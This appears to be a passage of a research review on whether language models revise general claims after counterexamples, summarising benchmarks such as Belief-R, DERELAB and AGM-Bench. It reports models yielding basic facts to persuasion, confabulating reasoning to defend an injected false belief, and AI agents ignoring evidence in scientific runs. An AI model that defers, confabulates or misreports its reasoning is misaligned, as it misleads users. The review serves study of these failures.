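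A model's visible answer can also become correct while its reasoning stays wrong. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an intervention that made a small reasoning model treat the user as having asked for something else, such as a reply in French. When the user asked in general terms whether that was the request, the model insisted that it was. When the user named the real request, the model complied, but its written reasoning still treated the false request as genuine and the real one as a change of mind.

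### Old information that comes back

A statement stays in the prompt after the user corrects it, and the model may use it again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, measured how often this happens with task requirements. In one example, the user asks for the price of four bags, suggests two instead, and then either confirms or drops the change. The right answer is $150 if the user confirms it and $300 otherwise.

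They built 414 tasks of this sort in mathematics, programming, database queries and the use of software tools, and tested eight models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Each task spanned several messages, and they scored only the final answer.

| Version of the conversation | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change suggested | 55.4% |
| User asks for clarification but changes nothing | 51.0% |
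| User suggests a change and confirms it | 49.9% |
| User suggests a change and drops it | 47.4% |

Much of the accuracy loss after a confirmed change comes from extra conversation of any kind, since clarification alone lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But old content also lowers accuracy. Accuracy was 90.9% when the user stated the changed task directly in a single message, and 85.1% when the single message gave the original requirement, then the change, then the confirmation.

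Chen and colleagues also examined tasks that a model solved when nobody suggested a change but failed when somebody did. Of the wrong answers to these tasks, 31% contained the old requirement after the change was confirmed, and 60% contained the rejected requirement after the change was dropped. The shares were higher in mathematics, at 48% and 68%, perhaps because models reused earlier calculations.

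The best models did better. Based on the figures for each type of task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 61% with no change and 62% after a confirmed change, while the much older Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 34% to 26%. Training raised the average accuracy of four smaller models after a confirmed change from 41% to 51%. One copy of each model was given only a clean statement of the final task, and a second copy, given the whole conversation, was trained to match the first copy's probabilities for each next word.

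Users decide what their own requirements are, so these models didn't have to weigh evidence or work out what followed from a fact. The result still matters for general claims, because a model's original claim stays in the prompt alongside the correction. If a model says that all mammals bear live young and then concedes that the platypus lays eggs, it could still draw on the first statement when the user later asks for a summary or a quiz.

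### Too stubborn or too easily moved

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) looked at what happens when a user questions a model's answer. They gave five models about 2,500 maths problems that had a solution and 2,600 that didn't, usually because information was missing or made no sense. After each answer, they tried three challenges in separate conversations: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was a realistic number but never the right answer.

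On solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers and more than 70% of its wrong ones, whichever challenge it received. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to these problems much more often. It corrected 62 to 70% of the wrong ones but kept only 57 to 69% of the correct ones.

The study's description of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as over-correcting is true only of the unsolvable problems. On solvable ones, it kept 98% of its correct answers when the user suggested 36. On unsolvable ones, it answered 36 1,127 times after that suggestion, around 200 times as often as after the other two challenges. It may have taken the user's word because a problem with no solution gives a model little to check a suggestion against. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The challenges also put pressure on the models without offering an argument or new fact, so a model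 that ignored them all might not ignore a counterexample.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, went further and tried to talk models out of five basic facts: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Their arguments offered no evidence against the facts. Some appealed to friendship and trust, while others claimed that a model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything, or used the model's earlier concessions against it.

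Every model gave way at some point. The 2025 models usually did so within three to eight turns, often after appeals to trust. Some of the 2026 models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected those appeals and pointed out the contradictions the user was trying to create, but yielded to longer sceptical arguments. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated even these facts as positions to defend with arguments, and gave them up when they ran out of replies. They suggest that a person who can't answer a clever sceptic will usually still believe that the Earth is round, although they didn't test any people.

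The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of five runs, and they counted suspending judgment as well as endorsing the falsehood. Some prompts also told the model to state the false claim plainly and without caveats, so a model that complied may have been following an instruction. The researchers accept that their results don't reveal what happens inside the model.

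This makes the platypus test harder to interpret. A model that withdraws "all mammals bear live young" has given the right answer, but if it would withdraw "the Earth is round" just as easily, the counterexample had little effect on its response.

### Telling agreement from acceptance

None of these experiments gave a model a counterexample to a universal claim and then asked about the claim. But they suggest what to add to a test that asks about the claim before and after the counterexample. Such a test may need an invented claim and an invented counterexample, because the platypus is so well known.

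After a model accepts an exception, checking whether it has revised the rule takes more than one kind of question. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5, false statements from a multiple-choice test. Models that rejected a statement when asked to verify it often failed to challenge it when a student or professor asked for reading on the subject. Across five languages, only 65% of replies to such requests contained any pushback. A model could therefore answer correctly when asked directly about all mammals and still help a student write an essay that assumes the false rule.

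| What the experimenter does next | If the model only agreed politely | If it accepted the counterexample and revised the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Says that dolphins lay eggs too | It agrees again | It rejects this and explains why |
| Asks whether every species of mammal bears live young | It may still say yes | It says no |
| Asks whether a newly discovered mammal must bear live young | It says yes | It says that this is very likely but not certain |
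| Asks for help with an essay on why all mammals bear live young | It helps without comment | It mentions the egg-laying species |
| Takes back the point about the platypus without giving a reason | It returns to the rule | It keeps the correction |

The false claim about dolphins and the unexplained reversal check for deference, and the other three tests check for upward propagation. A model could pass the deference tests and fail the propagation tests, which would mean it had accepted the platypus on good evidence without revising its general claim about mammals.

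## Models that see evidence weaken a conclusion and keep it

A model that tells a user "you're right" may only be deferring. Reasoning tests mostly avoid this problem because they present the new information as a premise in a puzzle, with no user to please. Even so, models often keep conclusions that the new premise weakens. Some correctly label the premise as evidence against the conclusion and still get the conclusion wrong.

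### The student and the library

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, borrowed the suppression task from psychology, where Ruth Byrne introduced it in 1989. People first read two premises, that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has an essay to finish. It follows that she will study late in the library. They then read a third premise, that she will study late in the library if it stays open. Most people now answer that she may or may not study late there, because the library could be closed, so the extra premise suppresses an inference they would otherwise draw.

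In a control version, the third premise is that if she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library. Textbooks are just another reason to go, so the conclusion still follows.

In both versions, the premises are p → q, p and r → q, where p is having an essay, q is studying late and r is the new condition. Readers can therefore tell the versions apart only by using everyday knowledge. They treat an open library as a further requirement, so the rule becomes (p ∧ r) → q, and p alone no longer implies q. They treat textbooks as an alternative, so the rule becomes (p ∨ r) → q, and p is still enough.

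The resulting test, Belief-R, has 1,744 such problems, which GPT-4 models wrote from a database of everyday causes and effects. In half of them, the inference runs backwards, from "she won't study late" to "she has no essay". Five people judged each forward problem, and Wilie and colleagues kept those on which at least four agreed. A model's update accuracy is its score on the 1,074 problems where the third premise adds a requirement, and its maintain accuracy is its score on the other 670. The overall score is the average of the two.

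The study tested about 30 models, the newest from 2024. Most of the smaller models that could handle the two-premise problems scored close to zero on updating. Of the eight large models, GPT-4 Turbo had the best average, 51.7%, with 16.8% on updating and 86.7% on maintaining. A model that always kept its first conclusion would average 50%.

Models with higher update accuracy tended to have lower maintain accuracy. Among the large models, Mixtral 8x22B had the highest update accuracy, 44.0%, when prompted to plan before solving, but its maintain accuracy was only 53.1%. Some models may have been more willing to answer "may or may not" without being much better at telling a requirement from an alternative. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference on average.

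Belief-R's update scores probably overstate the problem. Models have to say what must follow if the premises are true, and in strict logic p → q and p entail q whatever the third premise adds. A model that answers "she will study late" has therefore reasoned validly, but Belief-R marks it wrong because people read an unstated requirement into the third premise, the sentence about the library. That premise also isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't describe a student who had an essay to finish and stayed at home.

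### One new fact at a time

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, state their exceptions outright. DERELAB is a program that generates conversations about invented things, with names such as "Zibber" and "Atool", so a model can't answer from memory. It supplies some default rules, asks whether a conclusion holds, and then adds facts one at a time. After each fact, the model has to answer two questions:

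- Does the information support the conclusion (yes, no or unknown)?
- Did the new fact strengthen the conclusion, weaken it or have no effect?

Suppose the rules are that tools are generally shiny and that shiny objects generally float. The Zibber is a tool. A short conversation in DERELAB's style might then run as follows, with the correct answers alongside:

| New fact | Does the Zibber float? | Effect of the fact |
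|---|---|---|
| None yet | Yes | |
| The Zibber is shiny | Yes | Strengthens |
| The Zibber is also blue | Yes | No effect |
| The Zibber is an exception to the rule that shiny objects float | No | Weakens |

The last fact doesn't change the rule. Shiny objects still generally float, just as birds generally fly even though penguins don't. The reasoner only has to withdraw the conclusion about the Zibber.

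The full test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. Besides chains of default rules, it includes category trees, in which a kind of thing inherits the properties of broader kinds unless a fact blocks the inheritance. In some of the conversations with default rules, two experts of unequal reliability disagree. The program finds each correct answer by tracing which links remain unbroken, so the labels don't depend on human judgment. Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models. They ran one, Qwen3-32B, both with and without extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

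They concentrated on moments when a model had just answered yes and a new fact then either supported or defeated the conclusion. The bias gap is the difference in accuracy between the two cases:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts

For GPT-5.1 on default rules, this difference is 0.970 − 0.035, or about 0.94. After a defeating fact, the model judged the conclusion correctly only 3.5% of the time.

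The table shows some of the models' results on default rules. The last column covers facts that sound negative but change nothing, because an earlier fact had already defeated the conclusion and the model had answered no.

| Model | Conclusion right after a supporting fact | Conclusion right after a defeating fact | Defeating fact labelled "weakening" | Harmless negative fact labelled "weakening" |
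|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 20.4% |

GPT-5-mini recognized 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening but gave the right conclusion after only 20.3% of them. For at least three-quarters of the facts, it therefore labelled the fact correctly and still got the conclusion wrong. Sadhu and colleagues call this knowing without outputting.

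Llama-3.1-70B seems to show the same pattern, with 85.1% and 14.9%, but the last column shows that it applied the label "weakening" almost as often to negative facts that had no effect. It was probably responding to words like "not" and "exception" rather than to the facts' effect, as was Qwen3-32B without extended thinking. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 seldom made this mistake, so their labels are better evidence that they identified that effect.

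### Keeping a conclusion or retreating to "unknown"

A model that answers wrongly after a defeating fact may have kept its conclusion or moved to "unknown", which also counts as wrong. A separate measure from Sadhu and colleagues helps tell these apart. It counts how often a model finished on its own first answer and was wrong, in cases where the correct answer at the end differed from the one at the start. GPT-5-mini did so only 2% of the time, so it had probably moved to "unknown" in many of the cases it got wrong. Llama-3.1-70B did so 19% of the time, and they report that it often answered "unknown". The rates were 43% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Qwen3-32B without extended thinking.

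GPT-5.1 is therefore a better example of a model that sees the evidence and keeps its conclusion, even though GPT-5-mini's two numbers are more striking.

The instructions may also have contributed. For category trees, they defined "no" as the answer when a fact blocked the inheritance. For default rules, they listed "yes", "no" and "unknown" without specifying when to choose "no" over "unknown". That choice isn't obvious, because if the Zibber turns out not to be shiny, the argument that it floats no longer holds, but it might float for some other reason. On category trees, GPT-5-mini was right after 99.7% of defeating facts, and GPT-5.1 after 71.2%. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to the greater variety of new facts in the default conversations, but part of it could come from the clearer definition of "no" for category trees.

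A model that said yes to everything would have a bias gap of 1 without weighing any evidence. GPT-5.1's results on category trees show that it doesn't do this, but a milder tendency to say yes could still account for some of its gap on default rules.

The invented words don't seem to be the cause. Sadhu and colleagues tested seven models with real names such as "mandolin" in their place, and each model's accuracy on the conclusions in the default conversations changed by less than five percentage points.

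In branching category trees, each extra step between a relevant fact and the conclusion lowered the probability of the correct answer by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points in five models. GPT-5.1 showed no such decline. These conversations move from broad categories to narrow ones, so they don't show whether corrections also weaken in the other direction.

### Reversing the questions

In the standard version, the model answers the question about the conclusion before it labels the new fact, so its label may depend on that answer. To check this, Sadhu and colleagues put the labelling question first for six models.

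| Model | "Weakening" labels, standard order | "Weakening" labels, reversed order | Bias gap, standard order | Bias gap, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.0% | 26.4% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88.7% | 20.9% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 41.4% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 73.2% | 28.8% | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% | 53.3% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0% | 34.9% | 0.60 | 0.84 |

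When the order of the questions changed, the bias gap stayed about the same or grew, so the difficulty with defeating facts doesn't depend on that order. The labels were much less stable. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that models had partly chosen labels to fit their own answers, since a model that has just answered no can easily label the fact as weakening.

This explanation fits Gemma-4-31B, which had usually said no. It fits Qwen3-32B less well, because that model had usually answered the first question wrongly but still labelled the fact correctly. Sadhu and colleagues also suggest that answering the first question prompts some useful reasoning, which would fit both models.

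The reversed test didn't include GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 or Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-5-mini's 95.4% might therefore fall as sharply as Gemma's did.

### The effect of extended thinking

Qwen3-32B's bias gap, the difference between its accuracy after supporting facts and after defeating facts, was 0.67 without extended thinking and 0.01 with it. Extended thinking raised accuracy after defeating facts from 30.7% to 87.3% and lowered accuracy after supporting facts from 97.6% to 88.1%, so most of the narrowing came from the improvement after defeating facts. The model wrongly finished on its first answer in 48% of cases without extended thinking and 3% with it.

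In DERELAB, every model had to reply with a single word, so without extended thinking Qwen couldn't write down the rules and work through them. The result suggests that Qwen could do this reasoning but didn't when it had to answer at once. If so, figures for models without extended thinking may be weak evidence of how the same models behave when they have time to reason.

One model is weak evidence, however. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap on default rules was 0.67, although its errors were probably of a different kind. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that asking for step-by-step reasoning often made older models perform worse on default rules. Many of those models had no training in extended reasoning, which may explain the difference.

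### Rules for changing one's mind

DERELAB checks one conclusion at a time, but a reasoner who learns a new fact must also decide what to do with its other beliefs. Philosophers and computer scientists have a standard theory of how this should work, called AGM after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces the theory to their 1985 paper.

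AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows from them. K + φ is the result of adding a new sentence φ and drawing all the consequences. K ∗ φ is the result of revising K by φ, which may also mean giving up some existing beliefs. The theory sets out postulates that any rational revision should meet. According to *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), these postulates are based on the principle of minimal change, under which a reasoner should alter its beliefs as little as the new information allows.

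*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests models on six postulates. In the table, φ stands for "the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs and doesn't bear live young".

| Postulate | Condition | What it asks of someone who learns φ |
|---|---|---|
| Success | K ∗ φ contains φ | Believe it |
| Consistency | K ∗ φ contains no contradiction, unless φ contradicts itself | Don't also believe that all mammals bear live young |
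| Inclusion | K ∗ φ contains nothing that is not in K + φ | Add only what follows from φ and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If φ is compatible with K, K ∗ φ contains all of K + φ | If φ contradicts nothing, drop nothing |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ | Draw the same conclusions however someone words it |
| Preservation | Beliefs unrelated to φ stay | Go on believing that Paris is in France |

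For a counterexample to a universal claim, Success and Consistency matter most. Success requires the revised set to include the platypus, and Consistency then requires removing the universal claim that the platypus contradicts. A model that accepts the platypus and keeps the claim violates Consistency.

Inclusion and Vacuity don't constrain revision when φ contradicts the existing beliefs K. Vacuity applies only when there is no conflict, and Inclusion excludes nothing because K + φ is inconsistent and, in classical logic, a contradiction entails every sentence. A reasoner could therefore satisfy the first five postulates by forgetting everything except φ and its consequences. Preservation, as *AGM-Bench* uses it, rules this out.

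*AGM-Bench* gave seven models 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. All seven usually accepted the new information (Success) without contradicting themselves (Consistency), but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation by making changes that the information didn't call for.

If the *AGM-Bench* result on Consistency carries over to universal claims, models should usually withdraw such a claim when the prompt also contains a clear exception. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's 3.5% on DERELAB, though the two tests use different problems and *AGM-Bench* reports its results by postulate, not by type of claim.

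Models did worse when they had to revise several times in a row. They retained information that a later update had retracted, and they dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the original AGM postulates don't specify how one revision should depend on earlier ones. *AGM-Bench* therefore adds postulates from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Under one of these, if a new fact contradicts the previous one, the reasoner should end up believing what it would have believed if the previous one had never arrived. A model that retains retracted information breaks this rule.

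Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster over repeated ones. In DERELAB's default conversations, which also contain many updates, Qwen3-32B with extended thinking rarely got stuck on its first answer. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning helps or hurts over a long series of revisions.

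A high score on Success isn't always good. *From Doyle to AGM* notes that critics object to AGM's rule of always accepting new information, and that some theorists have developed versions that relax it. If a test rewards Success without telling the model that all new information is true, it penalizes justified rejections, such as dismissing a report that whales lay eggs.

### The search for a direct test

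None of these experiments isolates the failure where a model accepts an exception and still asserts the universal claim. Belief-R and DERELAB test conclusions about individual cases, a student in the first and the Zibber in the second. DERELAB never tests the rule itself, which is qualified by "generally" and so remains true even if the Zibber is an exception. A model could pass DERELAB by withdrawing every conclusion it should and still answer yes when asked whether all shiny objects float.

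A search in December 2026 found no study that gives a model a counterexample, checks that the model accepts it, and asks about the same universal claim before and after. Allaway and colleagues came close with their yes-or-no questions about birds and penguins, but didn't test whether models revise their claims.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest recent test. In one of its two tasks, a hidden rule labels each set of three numbers "yes" or "no". The model sees candidate rules and some labelled examples, and must list every rule that still fits.

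For example, suppose the candidate rules are that the numbers increase from left to right, that they add up to more than 10, and that the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5. The example (4, 5, 9), labeled "yes", fits all three. If (6, 5, 4) is also labeled "yes", the first rule no longer fits, because these numbers decrease. The second example is a counterexample to the universal claim that every set labeled "yes" is in increasing order. If its label is then corrected to "no", the first rule fits both examples again, and the other two don't, since both predict "yes" for (6, 5, 4).

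Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 gave wrong lists between 20.0% and 46.7% of the time in a pilot study with 135 problems that also included irrelevant remarks. The main experiments used two smaller models. The newer one, Qwen3.5-9B, failed 60% of the time on problems where a correction changed the answer. This measure is strict, because Xu and colleagues ran each problem three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong.

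The models also ranked all the candidate rules from most to least plausible. They often kept a rule low in the ranking after a correction had restored it, much as *AGM-Bench* found that models held on to retracted information. In other cases, a model ranked a surviving rule first but still left it off its list. This resembles the mismatch between labels and conclusions in DERELAB, but involves general rules.

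However, the scores don't show how often a model accepted a counterexample and still kept the rule. Xu and colleagues counted a list as right only if it matched the correct one exactly, so a model that wrongly dropped a good rule scored the same as one that kept a refuted rule. They also didn't ask separately whether the model accepted each labelled example. The models also didn't believe any of the rules beforehand, as a model might believe that all mammals bear live young.

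*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models discover a hidden rule by proposing their own examples and stating their current guess after every test, for up to 45 rounds. The recorded guesses could be used to calculate how often a model repeats a guess that the last answer refuted, but the paper mainly measures whether the model eventually finds the rule and how often it tries examples that its guess rules out. Telling models to try something opposite to their previous example, or to look for two complementary rules, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

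*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) has models guess rules based on categories such as animals and food. A model might see three vertebrates and guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". Testing more vertebrates will never expose the mistake, but testing an insect will. Across 12 models, the share of tests that refuted the model's current guess ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and models that mostly sought confirmation found the rule less often. These figures measure how well models look for counterexamples, not whether they give up a guess after finding one.

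*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) is less directly relevant because it asks models to produce a counterexample to a claim they know to be false. On the mathematical problems in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, some models also stated that their counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated". Recent models can therefore explicitly reject a general claim when asked to judge it. Whether they then withdraw the claim, excuse the exception or amend the rule is a separate question.

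Small changes would make DERELAB a direct test. Its rules could say "all shiny objects float" instead of "shiny objects generally float", and the defeating fact could be that the Zibber is shiny and doesn't float. The model would answer whether the Zibber floats and whether all shiny objects float, both before and after being given that fact.

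## Withdrawing, excusing or amending a rule

A model that accepts an exception and recognizes the conflict still has to decide what to do about the rule. To be consistent, it can withdraw or amend the rule, or keep the rule and reject or excuse the exception. Most experiments on this choice give the model the exception. Looking for exceptions is a separate skill. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested 12 models on it, and the best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found 75% of the hidden rules.

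### Rules and background assumptions

Suppose someone reports seeing a mouse lay an egg. The report refutes "all mice bear live young" only if the animal was a mouse, the egg came from it, and the observer saw clearly. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine made the general point, now known as the Duhem-Quine thesis, that observations test a rule only together with background assumptions. Let S be the rule, A the other assumptions, C the conditions of observation and O what they jointly predict:

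(S ∧ A ∧ C) → O

If O turns out false, at least one of S, A and C is false, but logic doesn't say which.

The standard example is the orbit of Uranus, which didn't match the predictions of Newton's laws. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and they then found Neptune. Mercury's orbit didn't match either, but astronomers found no hidden planet there, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the difference.

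*Evidence and Elimination* (2025) uses both cases to work out when an excuse is legitimate. It compares theories by their marginal likelihood, the probability that a theory M gives to the data D, averaged over everything the theory leaves open:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Here θ could stand for the mass and orbit of an unseen planet. Adding Neptune made the observed orbit of Uranus far more probable under Newton's theory. An excuse invented to fit a single observation usually makes a theory less credible, because a theory flexible enough to fit almost anything gives little probability to what happened. By this standard, "the observer confused two animals" can reasonably explain away one strange report about a mouse, but not the platypus, which many zoologists have examined.

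### How the question changes the answer

Minsu Kim and James Thorne tested whether models protect general knowledge in this way. For *Epistemology of Language Models*, they took 1,709 scientific generalizations from a collection of facts for school science questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo drafted a contrary observation for each, along with possible explanations, which they then filtered and edited by hand. For "young amphibians live in water", the observation was of a young amphibian living on land. They put three questions to nine models:

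- **Explanation:** Which explains the observation better, that young amphibians don't live in water, or that food or shelter on land may have influenced where they live?
- **Revision:** Which statement is more likely to be revised, that young amphibians live in water, or that no unusual predators or competition had driven them onto land?
- **Conclusion:** What follows from the rule (presented as a hypothesis) and the observation? Here the model wrote its own answer.

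The table shows how often some of the models protected the rule by pointing to special conditions or a faulty observation. Random guessing would give 50% in the first two columns.

| Model | Explanation | Revision | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.7% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama-2-7b | 62.1% | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
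| Flan-T5-Base | 61.0% | 81.3% | 6.0% |

Flan-T5-XXL protected the rule in 83.1% of cases when choosing an explanation, but in only 7.1% when choosing what to revise. For GPT-4, the rates were 79.5% and 15.6%. Kim and Thorne conclude that models protect general knowledge in some contexts but not in others.

The wording of the options could explain much of this difference. In the explanation task, the option that gives up the rule is an overstatement, since one amphibian on land doesn't show that young amphibians don't live in water. A model could reject that option for reasons unrelated to keeping the rule. In the revision task, the rule visibly conflicts with the observation, while the other option denies something not mentioned before. Still, some of the revisions were plainly bad. Given the observation that the kidney is not in the abdomen, GPT-4 chose to revise the anatomical fact rather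 than the statement that the observation contained no mistake.

The written conclusions are more informative, because the models could say what they liked:

- Against the hypothesis that cardboard is always nonmagnetic, an observation of magnetic cardboard led to the answer that not all cardboard is nonmagnetic. This is the right way to treat a universal claim.
- A Llama 2 model, told that protons have the least mass in an atom, replied that the user had made an error.
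- A GPT model, told of a monkey that laid eggs, concluded that monkeys can lay eggs.
- Phi-2, told of animals that used tools without any learning, concluded that using tools is a learned characteristic.

Phi-2's answer comes closest to keeping a rule in the face of an accepted counterexample, although nobody asked Phi-2 whether it accepted the observation.

When models did protect a rule, they were more likely to cite special conditions than to question the observation. Kim and Thorne compared 125 items of each kind and found this in both multiple-choice tasks. They suggest that models aren't used to denying what a prompt states.

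### Whether a rule deserves protection

Kim and Thorne treat all their generalizations as core knowledge, which a reasoner should be reluctant to give up. Sokol and colleagues' distinction between certainty and centrality counts against this. Certainty is how strongly someone holds a belief, while centrality is how much else they would have to revise if it were false. Much of physics and astronomy depended on Newton's laws, but a biologist who finds a young amphibian that doesn't live in water can simply amend the generalization that they all do, because very little else depends on it.

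The items also vary in what they test. Some rules are generics or contain the word "usually", so an exception doesn't refute them. In other items, the observation is a flat denial of the rule, such as "I observed that sunlight does not produce heat", rather than a particular case.

People don't always protect rules either. Kim and Thorne gave ten volunteers 100 multiple-choice questions each. Five did the explaining task, and all of them protected the rule more than half the time. The other five did the revising task, and only three of them protected it that often, though the remaining two still did so more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), participants faced with an inconsistency mostly changed or discarded an if-then rule and kept the particular fact. So a model that gives up a rule is not obviously less human than one that keeps it.

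Kim and Thorne also ran a small training experiment on GPT-2, a model from 2019. When they fine-tuned it on direct denials of general claims, it soon answered that those claims were false. When they fine-tuned it on contrary observations, it still affirmed the general claims after five passes through the data. This looks like a failure of upward propagation, but they measured only the answers about the general claims, so they can't rule out that GPT-2 never absorbed the observations.

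All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and their scores are history.

### Excuses and evidence in newer models

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested whether 13 recent models can produce a good excuse by giving each model two statements that seem to conflict and asking for an explanation that makes them compatible. For example, Cassie can hate coffee and still buy it every day if she buys it for her colleagues.

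A successful explanation had to imply the second statement when combined with the first, without contradicting the first. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, judged both conditions on 195 pairs of statements.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best success rate, 62.6% with extended thinking and 62.1% without. With extended thinking, it met each condition about 80% of the time but often missed one or the other. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 35.4% to 62.1% when it could think first, although longer reasoning was generally associated with less success. The pairs were everyday statements, not rules and counterexamples, and the scoring didn't cover whether an explanation was likely to be true. But the results suggest that models from 2026 can't reliably excuse an exception without creating a new gap or contradiction.

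*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports better results for newer models. Every model tested became, on average, less confident in a hypothesis after evidence against it and more confident after evidence for it, though the size of the changes varied greatly between models. If the hypothesis was that a drug increases a gene's activity, for instance, the evidence against it might be that a related drug significantly reduces that activity. However, such evidence only makes a hypothesis less likely, whereas a counterexample would refute it.

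Models may not withdraw, excuse or amend a refuted rule when they are working on a larger task. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined more than 25,000 runs in which AI agents carried out scientific work in eight fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief in response to refutation in only 26%. Those runs include routine computation as well as hypothesis testing, and the figures don't separate refuted universal claims from other failed expectations.

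### Repeated repair makes definitions longer

A definition is a universal claim in both directions. To define a game as an activity done for fun is to say that all games are activities done for fun and that all such activities are games:

∀x(Game(x) ↔ Fun(x))

If a game is defined as something fun, a counterexample can show that the definition is too narrow, by describing a game that isn't fun, or too broad, by describing something fun that isn't a game.

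In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models attack and repair definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, weed, expert, lying and forgiving. Each chain began with a short definition by Drucker, a philosopher. One model instance proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. They instructed the repairing model not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

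In the longest runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the results. The accuracy of the definitions rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, but their average length grew from 11 words to 95, and their conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The later definitions read increasingly like lists of special cases, despite the instructions.

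Many of the repairs responded to invalid counterexamples. Opus 4.5 judged 48% of the counterexamples valid at the start and 9% at the end. When Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds, the valid share fell from 69% for the first counterexample to between 17% and 30% in the second half. The instructions called for a revision every time, so a model couldn't answer that the definition already handled the case.

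Even these figures are probably too generous. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples from the Opus 4.5 runs and accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same ones. In 96 of the 108 disagreements, the human had rejected a counterexample that Opus 4.5 accepted.

Everyone agreed that a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun refutes "a game is an activity done for fun". Everyone also denied that a rural family whose nearest neighbor is two miles away shows that a neighbor need not live close by, because two miles can be close in the country. But when Opus 4.5 accepted children's make-believe as a game without rules, four of the five people said make-believe wasn't a game.

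The human raters often disagreed among themselves too. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of human raters, and 0.42 between Opus 4.5 and the majority of the human raters. Whether something counts as a game is partly a matter of judgment, unlike whether the platypus lays eggs.

Some corrections also failed to last. In the definitions of an expert, the requirement to understand principles, not just know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. Showing the models all the earlier rounds made no real difference to the quality of the counterexamples.

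These models, all from 2025 or earlier, changed the general claim after nearly every objection, good or bad, because that was their task. This is the opposite problem from keeping a refuted rule, but they would get full marks on a test that rewards every change to a rule.

### This penguin, all penguins or all birds

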